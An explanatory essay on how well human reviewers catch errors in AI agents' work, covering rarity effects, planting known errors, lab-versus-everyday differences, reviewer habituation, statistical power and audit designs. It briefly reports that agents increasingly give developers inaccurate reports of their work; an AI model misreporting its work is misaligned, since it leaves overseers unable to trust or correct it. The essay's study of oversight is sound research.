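In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last experiment, people caught 54% of the wrong answers with each display. By a rough calculation, they would catch 37% with the same d′ if rarity raised their criterion by 0.44, as it seems to have done for the radiologists. They would catch 25%, also with the same d′, if it raised their criterion by 0.78, as in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment.

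### Reading a trace and searching a picture

Those figures are based on the assumption that people read traces as they search pictures, which is only partly true. Someone searching a picture for a tool knows what tools look like and can see the tool in the picture. An agent's user rarely knows what kind of error to expect, and the evidence may be on a website or in a test nobody has run. Participants in picture experiments also give hundreds of answers per session, often within three seconds each, while checking an agent's answer takes minutes.

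The comparison is closest for approval prompts, which people answer quickly and nearly always in the same way. Some wrong approvals may therefore be slips that the user notices a moment later, like the ones people reversed with the correction key. A short delay before the agent acts would give the user time to cancel.

Reading a finished trace is more like reading a mammogram, because it stays on the screen and the reader decides when to stop. Rarity may cause missed errors there mainly by lowering the quitting threshold, since a user who expects no error has little reason to open another screenshot or try an unusual input. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, fixes rose briefly after a visible failure, which would fit this explanation, but that result comes from very few people.

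Watching an agent live differs from searching a lasting image because a wrong click may be visible only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes searches of lasting images from older experiments in which people watched for brief signals. Those older experiments also suggest that people find rare targets less often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied moving displays that people monitor continuously in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. A quitting threshold cannot directly explain misses on such displays, because there is no separate picture to stop searching. Making people search for longer would therefore be a poor remedy for errors missed during a live run.

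### Planting known errors in real work

Airport scanners in many countries already add a fictitious weapon to the images of some passengers' bags, and a message tells the screener it was fictitious as soon as the screener spots it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training. A company could likewise put known errors into some of its agents' work. This would also let it estimate the hit rate, the share of errors that people catch, which it can't get from session logs.

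Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. Planting wrong prices might teach people to check prices without helping them catch incomplete searches. Records of agents' actual mistakes are a better guide to what to plant than errors that are easy to invent.

To plant errors for reviewers to catch, Peh and colleagues first told a language model to state a falsehood about a test candidate's materials. The model refused in all five attempts, and sometimes gave the planted error away by explaining why. The researchers now use ordinary code to insert errors after the model has replied. If a reviewer misses a planted error in real work, the system also has to remove it before anyone acts on it.

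The added reviewing could take a lot of time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a company wants 10% of the outputs its reviewers see to be wrong. It would have to add 89 faulty outputs. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last experiment, reviews with the ordinary trace took just under four minutes on average. At that rate, reviewing the added outputs would take almost six hours.

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, and reviewers with a d′ of 1.5 then moved from the ideal criterion for a 2% error rate to the ideal one for 10%, they would catch about four more of the 20 real errors and reject about 13 more good outputs. Planting errors would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than three times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the six hours.

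The experiments on planted targets measured detection, not trust, so how much planting them harms trust is a matter of judgement. Evans and colleagues' radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case during their ordinary work. Users who had not agreed might reasonably resent an agent that misled them on purpose, and might start to doubt its correct work. An employer can ask reviewers for consent and reveal each planted error right after the verdict, but a software company that secretly planted errors for its customers to catch would find the practice much harder to defend.

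A second reviewer is an alternative to planted cases, although reviewers who share a bias may miss the same errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

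## How laboratory studies differ from everyday use

Laboratory hit rates come from people who knew they were in a study, usually took part for about an hour, and worked on tasks someone else had chosen. Errors were also far more common than in ordinary use. The table gives the likely effect of the other differences.

| Laboratory condition | Measured hit rate, compared with everyday use |
|---|---|
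| Instruction to judge whether a result is correct | Too high |
| Somebody else's task | Too low where users know the subject, otherwise unclear |
| Low stakes | Too low for important work |
| Five-minute limit | About right for short answers, too low for long work |
| Freedom to redo the task in a browser | Too high |
| Annotations made by hand | Too high for the new display |
| Tasks with one right answer | Too high |
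| One session with an unfamiliar tool | Probably too high |
| Participants from one firm or university | Probably too high for the general public |

### Instructions, tasks and stakes

Zhang and colleagues asked participants for correct answers while a researcher watched, and they acknowledge that this may have made people check more than they normally would. Hutchison and colleagues did not tell their programming students that some suggestions would be wrong, because a warning would have defeated the study's purpose.

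The evidence that asking people to review an agent's work affects how many errors they catch is indirect. In Anthropic's test, testers who had no reason to expect dangerous commands refused 13.6% of them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and they refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the shortest prompt. The requests also differed between the two studies, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. Researchers could measure that effect by giving two groups the same faulty output and asking only one group to judge it.

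Participants doing assigned tasks lack knowledge that users normally have. A real family knows whether it lives in Washington, but the original aquarium question left this out. In the test of the combined display, three participants disagreed with the agent's assumptions and would have changed them to meet their own standards. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also had people run a task of their own choosing in the first study, but they report error counts only for the three assigned tasks.

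Some everyday tasks are harder to check than the ones assigned in laboratory studies. People give agents work they know little about, as the developer who released a feature in Go did. Laboratory tasks also tend to come with clear requirements. In the experiment with silent defects, participants could reopen a full list of requirements at any time, but many real projects have no such list.

People are probably less careful in a low-stakes experiment than they would be with a payment or a medical form. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who would not use an AI system's output directly for high-priority work and another who accepted lower quality when rushing. A low-stakes experiment may therefore be a fair model of low-stakes work. Caring about the result does not always lead people to catch errors, however. Palod and colleagues paid a bonus for every correct verdict, but participants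 still accepted about half of the wrong answers, probably because most participants could not solve the problems.

### Time limits, browsers and the choice of tasks

The test of the combined display had a soft five-minute limit, which seems to have made little difference. People caught 54% of the wrong answers. In the earlier experiment on summaries, which had no such timer, people spent five to nine minutes on average on wrong answers and caught 52%. The comparison is rough because the questions and the agent's model differed. A limit would matter more for code, since people who fixed a silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, including the repair. For a short answer, five minutes may be more than many people would spend at home.

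People catch a larger share of errors when they have a browser, because they can ignore the agent and redo the task themselves. When participants had source links, 39% of the moves that Zhang and colleagues recorded were between the agent's answer and an external browser, compared with 9.6% when they had HANSEL. One participant repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. Few people would do that for a cheap purchase, and nobody could repeat several hours of an agent's work in five minutes.

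Annotating the new display by hand gives it an advantage in a study, because an automatic version would add its own mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also replaced screenshots that Magentic-UI had taken before a page finished loading. The hand-made display did not clearly improve accuracy, so there is little reason to expect an automatic one to do better.

Choosing tasks with a single right answer probably makes errors easier to catch, because a person can look up a price or a date. Zhang and colleagues kept 74 of 300 tasks from one benchmark after excluding open-ended ones, such as comparing Apple Watches. A report comparing watches contains many claims and may leave out the best watch. Readers can also reasonably disagree about which faults matter.

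### Habit, trust and who takes part

A one-hour study shows how people treat an unfamiliar agent, but they may become less attentive once they trust it. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this change in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub, by 400 reviewers who had each done at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

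Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. That argument is weak, since reviewers often comment when something needs changing, and better code would attract fewer comments. All four main agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved. Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, which suggests that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But each reviewer's experience grew as time passed, so the two are hard to separate.

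Invented figures show how the same rise in approvals could come from better code or from less careful reviewing.

| | Pull requests with a fault | Faulty ones not approved | Sound ones not approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Later, with better code and equal care | 33% | 90% | 50% | 37% |
| Later, with the same code and less care | 50% | 76% | 50% | 37% |

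Other evidence about trust is mixed. In the developer survey *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), people who used agents more also trusted them more, though the trend was not strong. A one-time survey cannot show whether using agents builds trust or people who already trust agents use them more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned engineers at two points in time and found scepticism and active steering at both. One engineer had been "overconfident in the output" at first and became cautious after early mistakes.

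The participants who fixed more silent defects in their second round had seen their earlier results, so experience could improve checking if people find out what they missed. Everyday users often get no such feedback. A single session therefore probably overstates how well a long-term user would do, but nobody has measured by how much.

The participants may also differ from everyday users. The three Magentic-UI studies recruited from a large technology firm, and Zhang and colleagues recruited from one university. Skill seemed to help people fix silent defects, so these participants may do better than the general public but worse than specialists working in their own field, such as an accountant checking a spreadsheet.

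### What a study of twelve people can detect

Even a perfectly realistic study needs enough errors for people to catch or miss. In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each of the 12 participants judged two wrong answers with each display, or 24 verdicts per display. If people judge m wrong answers with each display and the true hit rates are H₁ and H₂, the study has about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when

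$$H_2 - H_1 \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{H_1(1-H_1) + H_2(1-H_2)}{m}}.$$

With 24 verdicts per display and a hit rate of 54% for the ordinary trace, the new display would need a hit rate of almost 90%, which means catching about 21 of the 24 errors instead of 13. Zhang and colleagues had 28 wrong answers per display, so HANSEL would have had to raise the share that people corrected from 61% to about 91%. It raised that share by seven percentage points.

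The formula treats every verdict as independent. The comparison is somewhat more precise when the same people use both displays, but when each person judges only two wrong answers per display, much of the uncertainty comes from having so few verdicts.

Detecting a rise from 54% to 64% would take about 375 wrong answers per display. Researchers could get these from 188 people judging two each, or 38 people judging ten each. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their study had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference.

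### Newer models and older results

The Magentic-UI studies used GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5, from 2025. Zhang and colleagues analysed runs from agents that got about 40% of their benchmark tasks right. Agents in late 2026 fail less often and take on far longer tasks.

When an agent makes fewer errors, its users can be better off even if they become worse at catching them. For example, if an older agent gets 60 of 100 tasks wrong and its users catch 54% of the errors, they miss about 28. If a newer agent gets ten wrong and its users catch only 30%, they miss seven. The newer agent then does less harm, provided the missed errors are not much more serious. In a long task they may be, because the agent can build hours of work on one early mistake.

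Longer records also make checking slower. The runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed averaged about 12 steps, and people using source links took 168 seconds on average for the answers they got right. If checking time grew in proportion, a run of 59 actions, the median in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, would take about 14 minutes, and a run of 1,000 would take almost four hours. Most people would check only part of a run that long, so how well a display directs them to the right part would matter more than it did in the experiments.

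Better agents may get less supervision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, respondents said they need agents to be reliable before giving them more autonomy. They also want limits on what an agent can do, a view of its actions and a way to reverse them.

The remaining errors may also be harder to see. If a new model mostly stops making obvious mistakes, users will catch a smaller share of its errors even if they are as careful as before. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of developers' complaints between early 2025 and spring 2026. This fits the pattern but does not show how many such reports people missed.

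The percentages from the older studies are therefore poor predictions for current agents, but the studies' explanations of why people miss errors should stay relevant for longer. A list of steps can look reasonable and contain a wrong price, and a test that doesn't include a refund can't reveal that a program ignores refunds, whichever model wrote them.

### The case for laboratory work

Records of everyday use usually don't show whether each output was right, which is needed to calculate a hit rate. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether any particular approval in their 11,429 real reviews was a mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues knew the outcome of each of their silent-defect cases, but had only 71.

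Laboratory researchers can also give every participant comparable errors. In ordinary work, a careful user may write clearer requests and so see fewer mistakes, while an expert may get harder tasks, so comparing their raw records could make the better checker look worse. Dissanayake and colleagues defend planting defects because it ensured "comparable exposure" to correct and faulty code.

Experiments can also show what causes a difference. People who choose a new display for themselves may already be more careful than those who don't. Researchers can avoid mistaking that carefulness for an effect of the display by assigning displays at random or having the same people use each one in turn.

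These are good reasons to run experiments, but they don't make the results general. Researchers know the truth only about the errors they chose, and the hit rate depends heavily on that choice, as it did with the silent defects. Random assignment shows what a display does under the conditions of the experiment. HANSEL saved time partly because people with source links redid tasks in a browser. If they would simply accept the answer at home, HANSEL would save them little time. It might still help them catch errors, but that would be a different benefit from the one the experiment established.

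### Designs that could bridge the gap

Following the same people for months would show whether their checking changes. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) combined two years of activity logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62 professionals. In the logs, people who used AI wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. The survey respondents reported higher productivity but little other change. Logs can therefore reveal changes that people might not report, although people may also delete code that is correct or simply unnecessary.

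A better long-term study would also test error catching directly. Every few months, researchers could give the same users new outputs with known errors, taken from a fixed collection so that improvements in the agent could not affect the result. Users would still know they were being tested, but a decline in error catching would be much easier to interpret than a rise in approvals.

Planting errors in real work would come closer to ordinary conditions than laboratory studies do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this method for agents, but warn that employers could use the results for workplace surveillance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. They argue for the method but do not test it.

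The best evidence on how well planted errors measure performance comes from airports. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictitious threats that a European airport showed to 728 screeners over four years. The screeners knew they were being monitored but not which bags would show a fictitious threat. Those who found more of the fictitious threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items carried by undercover testers.

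The projected images did not give the true hit rate, however. Screeners found 79% of the items that testers carried and a higher share of the fictitious items in the images. According to Buser and colleagues, some of the images may have been unrealistically easy. Hit rates on them also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners had become familiar with the pictures. Planted errors in an agent's work could also inflate the hit rate if reviewers learned to recognise them.

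Measuring one person also takes many planted errors. Screeners needed about 100 each for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them. If 2.9% of an agent's outputs contained a planted error, the rate the airport aimed for with its bags, someone reviewing 20 outputs a day would need about 172 working days to see 100. A company that wanted only a team average could pool its reviewers' results and finish much sooner.

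No published study appears to have planted errors, with users' consent, in work they had given an agent for their own purposes, and then counted how many they caught. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study went to paid testers rather than people working on their own projects. Hutchison and colleagues planted errors in a real programming class, but only in single lines of code and without telling the students.

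A later audit avoids planting anything. Experts recheck a random sample of the outputs that users accepted, along with the ones they rejected. Suppose that users accept 950 of 1,000 outputs and reject 50. The auditors find that 12 of the rejected outputs were wrong, and that two of 200 sampled acceptances were wrong. That suggests 9.5 errors among all 950 acceptances, so the estimated hit rate is

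$$H = \frac{12}{12 + 9.5} \approx 56\%.$$

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two misses that the audit found. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among accepted outputs runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts the hit rate anywhere from 26% to 91%. Audits of rare errors therefore need large samples, or they need to oversample risky outputs and correct for it. Auditors can also miss errors, which would make the estimated hit rate too high.

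Researchers have already applied parts of this method to agents. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of final reports against the logs, and Patel and colleagues collected defects that developers fixed months after accepting the code. Neither study measured what share of errors the original users had caught. A company could both plant errors and run an audit, then compare the results, much as Buser and colleagues compared fictitious threats with undercover tests.
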